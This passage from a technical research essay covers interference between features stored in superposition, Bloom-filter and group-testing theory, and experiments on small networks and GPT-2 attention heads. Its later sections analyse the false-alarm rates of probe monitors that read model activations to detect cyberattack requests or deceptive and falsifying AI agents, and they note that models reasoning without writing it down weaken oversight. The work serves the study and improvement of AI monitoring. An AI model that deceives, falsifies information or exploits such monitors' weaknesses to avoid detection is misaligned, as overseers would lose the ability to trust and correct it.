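In Adler and Shavit's construction, an outside observer can read the features as reliably as the network can. The observer has the same activations and can copy the weights that the next layer applies to them. Anyone with the list of codes can average the activations over each code, apply a threshold of one half and get every feature right. The observer also has an advantage over the network, because they can apply a separate threshold to every feature, which the network has too few neurons to do.

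A trained network may not read its features reliably in the first place, because training rewards a low average error on the task, and a network can achieve that without reading every feature cleanly. Borobia and colleagues trained small networks with 50 to 400 neurons and more features than neurons, then tested how many features could be active before exact readings became unreliable. When training minimised the squared error, neither the network's own output nor a fitted probe was reliable with even one active feature. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, both were reliable with several active features.

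The observer may also look for a feature that the network doesn't use. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights lets a linear probe read the AND of any two inputs, even though no later layer has learned to use it. This is compatible with Adler and Shavit's lower limit, because the probe specifies which pair to look for, so the layer's weights don't have to. A successful probe for "French recipe" is therefore weak evidence that the network treats French recipes differently from other texts. Conversely, a network that needs only the combination may compute it reliably even if its separate readings of "French" and "recipe" are poor.

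Even when the network uses a feature, an observer who exactly copies its readout of that feature will also copy the readout's mistakes. If later layers respond to a French recipe as if it mentioned a dog, the observer will report a dog. That report is wrong about the text but accurately describes how those layers respond, so whether it counts as an error depends on what the observer wants to know.

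It also matters where the observer reads. In the five-neuron example, neuron 3 is on after the ReLU when the text is in French and mentions a dog. Later averaging and rounding remove that activity, so an observer who reads before those steps sees interference that won't remain. Reading too late can lose information. In Borobia and colleagues' untrained 400-neuron networks, a fitted probe that read the activations after the ReLU could handle 2.6 more active features than the network's own readout, while one that read the sums before the ReLU could handle 10.9 more. In the networks trained on the fourth power of the error, reading before the ReLU had almost no advantage.

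The observer's readout also needs a suitable nonlinearity. A linear probe without a threshold retains errors that the network may remove in its next step. But a threshold can also let a probe detect a feature that the network would have difficulty using. Hänni and colleagues distinguish features whose readings are close to 0 or 1 from features that are merely separable, whose readings for "present" and "absent" may be almost the same. A probe can place its threshold in a very narrow gap between these readings, but a layer with limited weights can widen that gap only so much, so the next layer may be unable to produce a clean signal from it.

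Finally, the observer has to find the right readout, and fitting a probe to examples may not do so. In the networks trained on the fourth power of the error, with twice as many features as neurons, Borobia and colleagues compared the network's own readout with probes fitted to the same activations. The two readouts tied at 50 neurons. At 400 neurons, the network's readout could handle two more active features than the fitted probe in all ten networks. The network's readout was one of the weighted sums that the fitting procedure could have chosen, and it scored better on the validation data in all 80 networks with at least 100 neurons, but the procedure never found it.

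These networks were small, and they were trained on graded features but tested on binary ones, so the size of the gap may not carry over to language models. An observer who copies the network's weights can avoid this particular failure. But a language model has no labelled output for most of its internal features, so the observer would first have to work out which weights read which feature.

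## Do trained networks behave as the theory predicts?

Small trained networks form overlapping neuron codes, and in at least one of them a false detection occurs when the codes of the active features together cover the code of an absent one, as in a Bloom filter. There is much less evidence for the predicted error rates. Most experiments vary the total number of features but keep the number of active features small. The one curve from a language model that seems to match Bloom's formula depends on only two informative data points.

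### Neuron codes in networks trained on logic

Adler and colleagues trained their sixteen-neuron network on 30,000 random inputs, about half of which contained at least one of the eight pairs it had to detect. The trained weights show how the network distinguishes a real pair from a false one, such as inputs 3 and 4, which belong to different pairs.

| Inputs that are on | Code neurons shared by both inputs | Neuron 3 | Correct output |
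|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 11 (real pair) | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 | mostly off | true |
| 3 and 4 (false pair) | 0, 4 | on | false |

Neuron 3 offsets the partial signal that the false pair sends through neurons 0 and 4. Its weights from inputs 3 and 11 have opposite signs, so a real pair leaves it mostly off. The other neurons with negative output weights work in much the same way, responding when only one member of a pair is present.

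A Bloom filter has no equivalent of these neurons, which turn on as evidence against a detection. Its only evidence against an element is a bit that is off. In a related network with 32 neurons, the codes had formed after about two passes through the training data, but the error was still high. The error disappeared only later, when the neurons with negative output weights settled into their final pattern. In that network, at least, the codes were not enough to eliminate the error without a way to cancel false signals.

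The codes are clear enough in the weights to show which inputs are paired. Adler and colleagues matched each input to the one with the most similar weights, ignoring their signs. This recovered nearly every pair, as long as the network had trained on enough examples to perform well. The result is good evidence that the codes are part of how the network works, because the method uses no information about the task except that inputs come in pairs.

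### Errors begin when there is no room for more codes

The sixteen-neuron network had twice as many neurons as pairs, so it did not need superposition. In a harder experiment, Adler and colleagues trained networks with 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons to detect between 2 and 64 clauses. Each clause was true when four particular inputs out of 32 were all on. They used ten random formulas for each setting. At all three sizes, training errors began when there were about as many clauses as hidden neurons.

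We can explain this limit by counting the neurons available for each clause. A neuron belongs to a clause's code if it has positive weights from all four of the clause's inputs and a positive weight to the output.

1. About half of the *n* neurons have positive output weights.
2. Each of these neurons has positive weights from about half of the 32 inputs, or 16.
3. A clause takes up four positive weights, so each neuron has room for about four clauses.
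4. Together, the n/2 neurons have room for 2*n* entries. If there are *m* clauses, each gets about 2n/m neurons.

For 32 neurons and 32 clauses, the theory predicts two neurons per clause, and the trained networks averaged almost exactly that. Errors began when the average number of neurons per clause fell below a threshold between 1.5 and 2. The networks could not free up capacity by using only positive weights, because a neuron would then respond equally to four inputs from one clause and four inputs from different clauses.

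These errors have a different cause from the false detections in a Bloom filter. Only four to six inputs were on at a time, and usually no more than one clause was true, so the number of active features hardly changed during the experiment. Adler and colleagues found no sign that overlap between the codes caused the errors, but errors increased with the number of clauses that had no code.

The networks also fell far short of what is possible in theory. Adler and Shavit's construction can compute many more features than there are neurons when so few features are active. The trained networks began to fail at the point where they would have needed superposition, and Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the networks did not really achieve it. They also report that networks trained on two-input clauses could handle many more clauses, because the codes of small clauses can share more of the positive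 weights. The limit of one clause per neuron is therefore specific to this task and to the solution that training found.

### Reading a trained network's codes from outside

In another experiment, Adler and colleagues tested how well someone could read features from the codes alone. A network with 128 inputs and 128 hidden neurons had to detect whether any four consecutive inputs were on. Each possible starting position of such a run counts as a separate feature.

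The codes used 70 of the 128 neurons. Each code contained 12.8 neurons on average, and two codes shared an average of 2.35. Random codes of that size on 70 neurons would share an average of 2.33. The average overlap is about what Bloom's formula assumes, even though the codes were learned rather than random.

Adler and colleagues read the features with a version of the cover readout that reports a run when every neuron in the run's code exceeds a set level. The next table compares this readout with the networks' own yes-or-no answers, averaged over 50 trained networks with 2,000 test inputs each.

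| | Network's own answer | Readout of the codes |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 0.71% | 6.82% |
| Missed runs | 1.65% | 7.66% |

The outside readout gave nearly ten times as many false positives as the network. One likely reason is that it used only neurons with positive output weights, so it ignored the neurons that cancel false signals. A simple formula set the level for each neuron, and a better choice of levels might have reduced the errors. Unlike the network, the readout also identified where the runs were, and it listed exactly the right set for 83 per cent of inputs.

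Some of its errors were close to the right answer. In one sample, it reported a run starting at position 61 when the real one started at position 62. Those two runs share three of their four inputs. Bloom's formula does not predict such near misses, even though the average overlap between the codes matches the random case.

### A small network that works like a Bloom filter

The closest match to the theory is a small network that Gibson trained in 2026. Its input was a weighted mixture of a few tokens chosen at random from a large vocabulary. It had to give the chosen tokens equal probability, regardless of their weights, and give the others almost none. The trained network seems to do this in four steps.

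1. Each token has a neuron code. The input weights fall into two clearly separate groups, so it is easy to see which neurons belong to which code.
2. The codes of the chosen tokens add up, so a neuron used by several tokens receives a larger total than a neuron used by one.
3. The hidden layer brings these totals close to a common level. This removes most of the information about how many tokens use a neuron and leaves an approximate union.
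4. The output for each token adds up the union over that token's code. A token gets the highest score if its whole code is on.

When the chosen tokens' codes together include every neuron in another token's code, that token gets nearly the same probability as the correct ones. This is the false detection that Bloom filter theory describes, although nobody designed the network as a filter. In the examples Gibson examined, a token with one neuron missing from the combined codes got a much lower probability.

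The third step turns summed activity into nearly on/off activity, so the trained network avoids much of the interference that affects an ordinary linear probe.

Part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, compare Gibson's network with one of their own and list nearly the same open questions for both. It is unclear why the positive weights within a code are not all equal, since a simple on/off code would not need them to differ. It is also unclear why the output weights differ slightly from those that would reverse the input weights, and why the trained networks perform better than hand-designed versions. Another open question for Gibson's network is why the correct tokens receive such nearly equal probabilities.

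Gibson chose the tokens at random, which is the case Bloom's formula covers. The results show what a false detection looks like, but they do not include a curve of how its frequency grows with the number of tokens. Training on related tokens could produce different codes.

### Codes that are more even than random ones

The network of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim had 50 neurons and 100 inputs. For each input, the network had to output the input's value if positive and zero otherwise. On average, two inputs were nonzero at a time. After training, every feature had a code of five to seven neurons, and every neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes. With random codes, the number of codes per neuron would have had a standard deviation of about three, so the trained codes were spread much more evenly across the neurons than random ones would have been.

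To check that the codes identify the features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity produced by one feature to the neurons of another feature's code, for every pair of features with codes of the same size. The strongest output was always for the feature whose neurons received the activity, so it depends on which neurons are on and not on their exact levels.

They then built simplified networks with their own five-neuron codes, using one weight for neurons inside a code, another for neurons outside it and a single scale for the output. The table shows each network's average fourth-power error relative to that of the trained network.

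| Five-neuron codes | Error relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Every neuron in the same number of codes | 1.67 |
| Random, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Every neuron in the same number of codes, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |

The same simplified network with the trained codes had an error of 1.13. Carefully arranged codes therefore did as well as the trained ones, and random codes did clearly worse. Equal codes with small overlaps also work better in group testing, so the theory correctly predicts how to arrange the codes here.

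The theory is less successful at predicting the size of the codes. For two active features on 50 neurons, the formula for the best Bloom filter gives codes of about 17 neurons, roughly three times the size that training produced. Five-neuron codes were also the best of the hand-designed ones, so the mismatch does not seem to be a failure of training. The network has to return the strength of each feature, while a Bloom filter only has to report whether the feature is present. Larger codes make a complete false match less likely, but they also cause more features to share neurons, which probably makes their strengths harder to recover.

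Whether shared codes form at all can depend on how training measures errors. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim minimised the squared error, the network computed half of the features almost perfectly and ignored the rest. With each of the five higher powers they tried, from 2.5 to 8, the network handled the features about equally well. These higher powers heavily penalise ignoring a feature, which fits the difference that Borobia and colleagues found between the second and fourth powers.

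An earlier version of the 50-neuron network seemed to compute 100 functions in superposition, because its error was lower than expected for a network that computed only 50. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced this advantage to a path that bypassed the neurons and mixed the inputs together. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed this path before training their version, so it cannot explain their result.

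Networks trained on other tasks can also learn solutions without small codes. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a small network to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs and found dense circuits, which spread the computation over many neurons. The cover readout would describe such a network poorly.

Language models train on the probability they give to the correct next token, not on squared errors or fourth powers. Gibson's network used a closely related measure and did form codes, which is some reason to think language models could too. But its training data specified exactly which tokens should be equally likely, while real text shows only one next token at a time.

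### Attention heads that detect repeated words

Balogh searched GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads, for heads that act as Bloom filters by detecting whether the current token has occurred before. For each token, an attention head divides a fixed amount of attention among that token and the ones before it, then copies information from each in proportion to its share.

The search used 100 sets of sentences. In each set, one version repeated a word, as in "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine". Another version replaced the second occurrence with a synonym such as "physician", and a third had no repeated content words. Four heads gave a repeated word at least 51 times as much attention as an ordinary earlier word. For the next-best head, the ratio was 2.7.

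The main test measured false detections as the number of different tokens in the text increased. Every text was 200 tokens long and contained between 5 and 180 different tokens, five new tokens as probes, and padding. A false detection was a new token that put more than a tenth of its attention on earlier tokens. The table names each head by layer and number, so L1H11 is head 11 in layer 1.

| Different tokens | L1H11 | Bloom curve fitted to L1H11 | L0H1 | L0H5 | L3H0 |
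|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62.7% | 62% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 20 | 97.3% | 97% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| 180 | 100% | 100% | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% |

The results for L1H11 fit Bloom's formula almost perfectly if the filter has about 5 bits and 0.86 positions per token. This is weak evidence, because the fit has two adjustable parameters and three of the five data points are 100 per cent. Many rising curves that level off at 100 per cent would fit equally well. For example, 1 − 0.895 × e^(−0.175k), where *k* is the number of different tokens, matches all five points to within rounding.

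The fitted code size of 0.86 is also a problem for the interpretation, because a real code must have at least one position. Even if we round it up to one, doubling the number of stored tokens would at most double the false detection rate. The theory mainly predicts a much steeper rise when codes contain many neurons, and we cannot test that prediction on a head like this.

Fixing the length of the text may also leave another explanation open. As the number of different tokens increases, they replace padding and take up more of the 200 positions. A head that spread its attention evenly would give 20 positions together a tenth of its attention, the threshold for a false detection. If the measurement leaves out attention to padding, some of the rise could come from the tokens taking up more positions rather than from a filter filling up.

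### Two heads that are too accurate

Two attention heads in GPT-2 small, L0H1 and L0H5, do not follow the Bloom curve. Heads in this model compare tokens using lists of 64 numbers, so Balogh compared these two with a 64-bit Bloom filter. With 180 stored tokens, such a filter would make false detections at least 94 per cent of the time, while L0H1 made them 4.0 per cent of the time and L0H5 0.7 per cent.

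The comparison probably underestimates the heads' memory. A Bloom filter stores all its elements in the same bits, but an attention head has a separate list of 64 numbers for every earlier token and compares the current token with each of them. Its memory therefore grows with the length of the text, and adding a token does not obscure the others. False detections from a union are instead a risk when a single layer represents many features at one position.

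### A capacity curve that disappeared

The attention head L3H0 at first seemed to be the best example of a Bloom filter. In an earlier experiment, its false detections rose with the number of different tokens, and the fitted curve had an R² of 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit gave a capacity of 59 bits, close to the 64 numbers that each head uses. But the texts also got longer as Balogh added different tokens, so the experiment could not separate the effect of text length from the effect of the number of different tokens.

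L3H0 made false detections 100 per cent of the time when the length was fixed at 200 tokens, even with only five different tokens, and so did three ordinary heads. L3H0 apparently attends to the earlier text whether or not the new token has occurred before. Balogh therefore removed it from the list of heads that detect repetition and attributed its original curve to the length of the text.

Length may not be the whole explanation. In a second check with 50 distinct tokens, the false detection rate was 100 per cent at every length from 55 to 200 tokens. The original fitted curve gives about 69 per cent for 50 distinct tokens, so the experiments probably differed in some other way too. The excellent fit to Bloom's formula did not show that the head worked like a Bloom filter.

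### False responses to similar words

The heads also responded to words that resembled an earlier word. When a synonym such as "physician" replaced the repeated word, L1H11 gave the original word 29 per cent as much attention as it did when the word was repeated exactly. The figure was 8 per cent for L0H1 and 1 per cent for L0H5.

Balogh then tested 100 words against others at ten levels of similarity, measured by the cosine similarity between GPT-2's internal vectors for the words. For "chapter", the close match was "sections" and a more distant one was "trilogy". The table shows how often the false response passed the threshold of a tenth of the attention.

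| Head | Cosine similarity of 0.9 | Cosine similarity of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| L1H11 | 85% | 1% |
| L0H1 | 58% | 0% |
| L0H5 | 37% | 0% |

A standard Bloom filter gives every element an effectively random code, so "sections" would be no more likely than "sulfur" to match "chapter". Balogh compares the heads to a "distance-sensitive" filter, a later design that gives similar elements similar codes. The comparison fits the finding that false detections fall mainly on features related to the active ones. However, a single earlier word, "doctor", is enough to cause a false response to "physician". Such responses are therefore not evidence of whether several unrelated features can jointly produce a false detection, which is the event Bloom's formula describes.

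The three remaining heads rarely missed a real repetition, with miss rates of 0.0 per cent on about 36,000 repetitions in 761 Wikipedia passages. This resembles the Bloom filter's guarantee against missed detections, but the definitions make the result look somewhat better than it is. A head missed a repetition if it gave the earlier occurrence less than 1 per cent of its attention, while a false detection required more than 10 per cent. Giving the earlier occurrence 5 per cent was therefore enough to avoid a miss, even though giving 5 per cent to a different token was too little to count as a false detection.

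Balogh found similar heads in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and Pythia-160M, but none in a randomly initialised copy of GPT-2 small. These models therefore seem to learn to detect repetition. The evidence covers how the heads behave but not how their weights produce that behaviour. All four models are also small by current standards, with at most 708 million parameters.

### What remains untested in language models

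Some evidence suggests that features in larger models interfere slightly more than random directions would. Borobia and colleagues examined 40 published sets of feature directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the layers of one language model. For each set, they calculated the average squared interference under the best possible linear readout. It was 0.6 to 20 per cent above the theoretical minimum, compared with at most 0.05 per cent for random directions.

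Even a 20 per cent increase in interference has a noticeable effect on false detections. If the increase were spread evenly over the features, it would be like having 48 active features instead of 40. In the example with 1,000 neurons and 100,000 features, the linear readout would then make about 1,100 false detections per input instead of 620.

Borobia and colleagues also calculated how many features could be active before at least one could no longer be read reliably with any weighted sum and threshold. All 40 sets reached this point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than random directions of the same number and size. This is a worst case, set by the most vulnerable feature and an unfavourable combination of features and strengths, so it does not show how often errors occur on ordinary text.

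The extra interference seems to come from what the models learned. When autoencoders were trained in the same way on a real model and on a randomly initialised copy, those trained on the copy were within 0.7 per cent of the minimum in all ten layers. This may be because a trained model gives related features similar directions, which random directions cannot reproduce.

Interference also seems to affect the connections between features. A 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability publication, describes "interference weights", which make features look connected only because they overlap. These weights appear in toy models and resemble patterns that Anthropic had already seen in a real language model. The finding is preliminary, and the note gives no count of false detections.

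The most direct test would be to plot false detections in a language model against the number of active features. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to do this, although one would be easy to overlook. The main obstacle is again the lack of a complete list of active features to check the detections against.

For some features, a researcher can tell from the text whether the feature is present. They could collect texts that do not mention a dog, count how often a probe for "dog" gives a false report, and group the results by the number of active latents in a sparse autoencoder. The number of active latents would still be only an estimate of *k*. Texts with the most active features might be longer or cover different subjects, so the researcher would have to control for these differences to avoid another curve like the one for L3H0.

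## What do these rates imply for a monitor that reads features?

A monitor raises an alarm when a readout of a model's internal activity detects a given feature, such as "the user wants help with a cyberattack". Because it checks many tokens for something rare, even a very small false-detection rate can make nearly all of its alarms false. Probes tested in 2025 and 2026 often flag around 1 per cent of ordinary inputs, and there is little evidence on how much of that comes from interference. But the theory predicts when interference should get worse, which helps in setting thresholds and designing a test.

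Monitors that read features matter more as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, so reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

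### From a rate per token to a number of alarms

Suppose a monitor falsely detects its feature on 1 token in 100,000. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a 1,000-token answer is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1000, or about 1 per cent. If 1 answer in 100,000 is harmful, the monitor produces about 1,000 false alarms for every harmful answer, even if it never misses one.

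| False detections per token | 1,000-token answers flagged | False alarms per harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 100 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 1 |

A monitor also flags more answers when it watches more features. One that watched 50 features, each with a rate of 1 in 100,000, would flag about 39 per cent of answers.

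In the Gemma 2 2B layer with about 100 active features, the estimated false-detection rate for random directions was 0.8 per cent per token at a threshold of 0.5. That rate would trigger a false alarm on almost every 1,000-token answer. Raising the threshold to 0.89 reduces the rate to 1 in 100,000, but the readout then detects a feature of strength 1 on only 70 per cent of the tokens where it is active. Reducing the rate to 1 in 100 million requires a threshold of 1.17, which lowers detection to 21 per cent of those tokens. However, the feature may be active on many tokens in a harmful answer, so the monitor can miss most of them and still catch the answer.

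False detections tend to come in runs, because features such as "the text is in French" stay active for whole passages and errors on neighbouring tokens are therefore unlikely to be independent. If a run lasts ten tokens on average, a monitor with a false detection rate of 1 in 100,000 tokens wrongly flags about 0.1 per cent of answers, compared with 1 per cent if the errors were independent. Comparing monitors therefore requires knowing whether their rates are per token, per turn or per conversation. For this reason, *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proposes auditing the unit of an alarm separately from the probe's accuracy.

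Averaging over tokens also helps a monitor less when features persist from one token to the next. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on its average score over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a single spike would not flag a whole exchange. In the Gemma 2 2B estimate, this averaging would remove practically all false detections if interference were independent from token to token. If half of the interference's variance came from features that stay active throughout the 16 tokens, the false detection rate would fall only from 0.8 to 0.05 per cent.

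### Measured false-alarm rates

The most detailed figures come from Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind, in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They tested probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes in the next table and set the thresholds without any long prompts. In setting the thresholds, they gave false alarms on ordinary requests ten times the weight of missed attacks. The long benign prompts consisted mostly of code and averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

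| Probe | Short benign prompts flagged | Long benign prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11.4% | 1.7% |
| MultiMax, highest token for each of 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, highest average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |

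Averaging the probe's scores over a long prompt dilutes the signal from a short attack, so the probe misses it. Taking the highest score avoids this, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. The selected probe is a good compromise, but if 1 prompt in 100,000 were an attack, it would produce about 770 false alarms for every short attack it caught.

Both companies therefore use a probe to choose which inputs get a check that needs more computation. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, sending about 8 per cent of prompts to a language model gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone. Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for a month, without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05 per cent. These figures include correct alarms, so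 the false-alarm rates can only be lower. But if 1 exchange in 100,000 were harmful, at least 49 of every 50 refusals would be mistakes.

Studies of lying usually report AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still be a poor monitor. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the actions of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and used linear probes to look for falsified information. The AUROC was 0.979, but with a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe detected only 56.8 per cent of the cases. With a threshold that flagged 1 per cent, it detected 18.9 per cent. Even at the stricter threshold, an agent would have an 18 per cent chance of triggering at least one false alarm over 20 independent neutral turns.

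If the scores followed two normal curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would mean detecting about 79 per cent of cases at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate and 71 per cent at 1 per cent. The actual drop is much steeper, which suggests that a few neutral turns have unusually high scores. Either a mixture of sparse and dense inputs or a few turns that resemble falsification could cause this. The comparison is rough because the false-alarm rate is per turn, while the detection rate is per whole sequence of actions.

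*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) gives a more extreme example. On one dataset, a probe of Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

The best evidence on sparse-autoencoder features concerns ranking rather than false-alarm rates. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the AUROC of probes on 113 datasets and found that adding sparse-autoencoder probes to a set of standard methods slightly lowered average performance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) also included sparse-autoencoder features when they tested deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), logistic regression was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts. The methods differed less at telling deceptive responses from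 honest ones, so the choice of negative examples can affect which probe looks best.

Some sparse-autoencoder features would be unusable as simple alarms. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a family of features that are active on more than 90 per cent of tokens. Others respond far more strongly to the marker at the start of every text than to ordinary words. One of these is labelled "monetary values and financial information", so a monitor that used the feature's highest value over a whole text would give a high reading whether or not the text mentioned money.

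### Three causes of a false alarm

Group testing and Bloom filter theory make predictions only about false alarms caused by interference. False alarms can also occur because a readout learned a related concept instead of the intended one, or because its threshold was set using data that do not represent the inputs it monitors.

| Cause | What produces the alarm | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
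| Interference | Several features, none of them enough alone | Removing one large contributor stops the alarm |
| Related concept | One other feature that is enough alone | The alarm also occurs on sparse inputs with that feature |
| Unrepresentative threshold | Scores that are higher for a whole kind of input | The probe still ranks inputs well, and a new threshold helps |

The boundary between interference and a related concept is not always sharp. At a threshold of 0.5, "wolf" causes a false detection of "dog" by itself if it adds 0.6 to the readout of "dog", but if it adds 0.4, a false detection also requires small contributions from other features. Editing the text or subtracting a feature's contribution from the activations can show which features an alarm depends on, and is better evidence of this than the probe's accuracy. Shi and colleagues point out that a successful probe shows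 only that information is present, and that claims about causes require an intervention.

Plenty of evidence shows that probes learn concepts related to their targets. Kramár and colleagues' probes flagged 5 to 17 per cent of short, legitimate security questions, such as how a past data breach worked, compared with 0.1 to 1.9 per cent of ordinary coding prompts. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did. In *The Geometry of Lies*, with one dataset excluded, the detector that transferred best to new kinds of lie was built from examples of sycophancy, without a deceptive role. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reviews evidence that linear probes often fail on negated statements because they can mistake the wording of a denial for a lie.

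Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that seemed to detect AI-written text, with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops, which were more common at the end of the AI texts in the dataset. Some apparent false alarms may be errors in the labels. The combined vote of three language models differed from the labels on a quarter of 1,000 sentences from a standard grammar dataset, and a feature that seemed to detect bad grammar had identified some of these mistakes.

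Thresholds also cause clear failures. Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe flagged 1 per cent of short benign prompts but 82 per cent of long ones. Length alone could explain a jump of this size, even if the number of active features at each token stayed the same. If the short prompts had 10,000 tokens and each stretch of 10,000 tokens had an independent 1 per cent chance of causing an alarm, about 60 per cent of 900,000-token prompts would cause one.

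The evidence for interference in monitors is indirect. Overlap between features is well documented, but the published rates do not separate alarms caused by several unrelated features from other alarms. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons in language models rarely add two unrelated concepts to the activations at once, which could mean less interference than random codes would produce. However, many neurons add to the same activations, so their contributions can still combine into a false detection.

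We can roughly estimate the share of false alarms due to related concepts in one case. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe flagged 6.7 per cent of legitimate security questions and 0.7 per cent of ordinary coding prompts. If the two groups differ only in how closely they resemble attacks, that resemblance causes about nine tenths of the alarms on security questions. But if security questions made up 1 per cent of traffic, they would account for only about 9 per cent of all false alarms. The other 91 per cent could have any of the three causes, so we cannot estimate the share due to interference from these data.

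### Setting thresholds by feature density

An average false-alarm rate applies only to traffic with the same mix of sparse and dense inputs as the test data. In the layer of 1,000 neurons, a linear readout with a threshold of 0.5 falsely detects a given feature on 0.02 per cent of inputs with 20 active features and 3.9 per cent of inputs with 80. The average is 0.2 per cent if 5 per cent of inputs are dense, and almost quadruples if 20 per cent are, with the same readout and threshold. If developers publish a rate for each density, others can calculate the average for their own traffic.

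The same problem affects thresholds. The next table shows two thresholds for this readout, each chosen to give a false-detection rate of 1 in 100,000 at one density.

| Threshold | False detections, *k* = 20 | Detected when active, *k* = 20 | False detections, *k* = 80 | Detected when active, *k* = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, set at *k* = 20 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 1.7% | 92% |
| 1.21, set at *k* = 80 | practically none | 7% | 1 in 100,000 | 23% |

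A threshold set on sparse inputs gives over a thousand times the intended false-alarm rate on dense ones. Setting it on dense inputs keeps the rate below the limit for all inputs, but this readout then misses most active features even when there is little interference. A monitor should therefore meet its false-alarm limit on dense inputs, but it can use different thresholds for different inputs.

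In the random-direction model, the threshold for a fixed false-detection rate is z√(k/n), where *z* is 4.26 for a rate of 1 in 100,000. A monitor could estimate *k* with a sparse autoencoder and adjust the threshold for each input. It could instead use the squared length of the activations before any rescaling, which takes less computation and in this model is close to the sum of the squared feature strengths. Alternatively, the monitor could keep the lower threshold and send alarms from dense inputs to a slower classifier. The stricter threshold gives only 23 per cent detection, so using a second classifier may be the only useful option.

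Very low rates also take a lot of data to verify. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 independent benign inputs with no false alarms. Verifying the rate at several densities takes that many inputs for each density. A test with a few thousand inputs might produce no false alarms even if the monitor would produce hundreds a day in use.

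### When requiring several features to agree helps

A monitor could reduce false alarms by raising an alarm only when it detects two features together, such as "the text describes a toxin" and "the text gives instructions". The benefit depends on whether the two features' codes share neurons. In the layer of 1,000 neurons with 80 active features, the cover readout has a 1.2 per cent chance of falsely detecting a given feature.

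| Neurons shared by two 20-neuron codes | Probability of falsely detecting both |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.014% |
| 10 | 0.13% |
| 20 | 1.2% |

The probability of falsely detecting both features is r^u, where *r* is the share of neurons that are on and *u* is the total number of neurons in the two features' codes, counting shared neurons once. A joint false detection is about nine times as likely when the codes share half of their neurons as when they share none.

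For linear probes, the equivalent check is to measure the angle between their directions. With 40 active features and a threshold of 0.5, two probes at right angles are both wrong on about 0.004 per cent of inputs. With a cosine similarity of 0.5, this rises to about 0.07 per cent. Related features often have similar directions, so combining their probes may help the least, even though they seem the most natural pairs to combine.

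Even when two features' codes share no neurons, their errors are not fully independent, because a dense input makes false detections of both more likely. Suppose 5 per cent of inputs have 80 active features and the rest have 20. Multiplying the two features' average rates for the cover readout predicts about 1 joint false detection in 2.8 million inputs. The actual rate is about 1 in 140,000, which is 20 times as high, and nearly all the joint false detections occur on dense inputs.

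Combining a probe with a classifier that reads the text may be better. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores were less correlated with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores were with each other. Averaging the probe and one classifier also let fewer attacks through than averaging two classifiers. The experiment compared systems at the same false-alarm rate on ordinary conversations, so it does not directly measure how often the same input falsely triggers both the probe and the classifier.

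### A test that changes only the number of active features

To detect interference, a researcher has to increase the number of active features without changing the length or topic, for example by using recipes.

1. Choose a property that anyone can check from the text, such as a mention of a dog, and fix the probe and its threshold.
2. Write recipes of 300 tokens that mention no dog and end with the same sentence. Give each one 20 places where a plain phrase can be swapped for one of equal length that adds a property, such as a date, a city or a joke.
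3. Make versions of each recipe with 0, 5, 10 and 20 random swaps.
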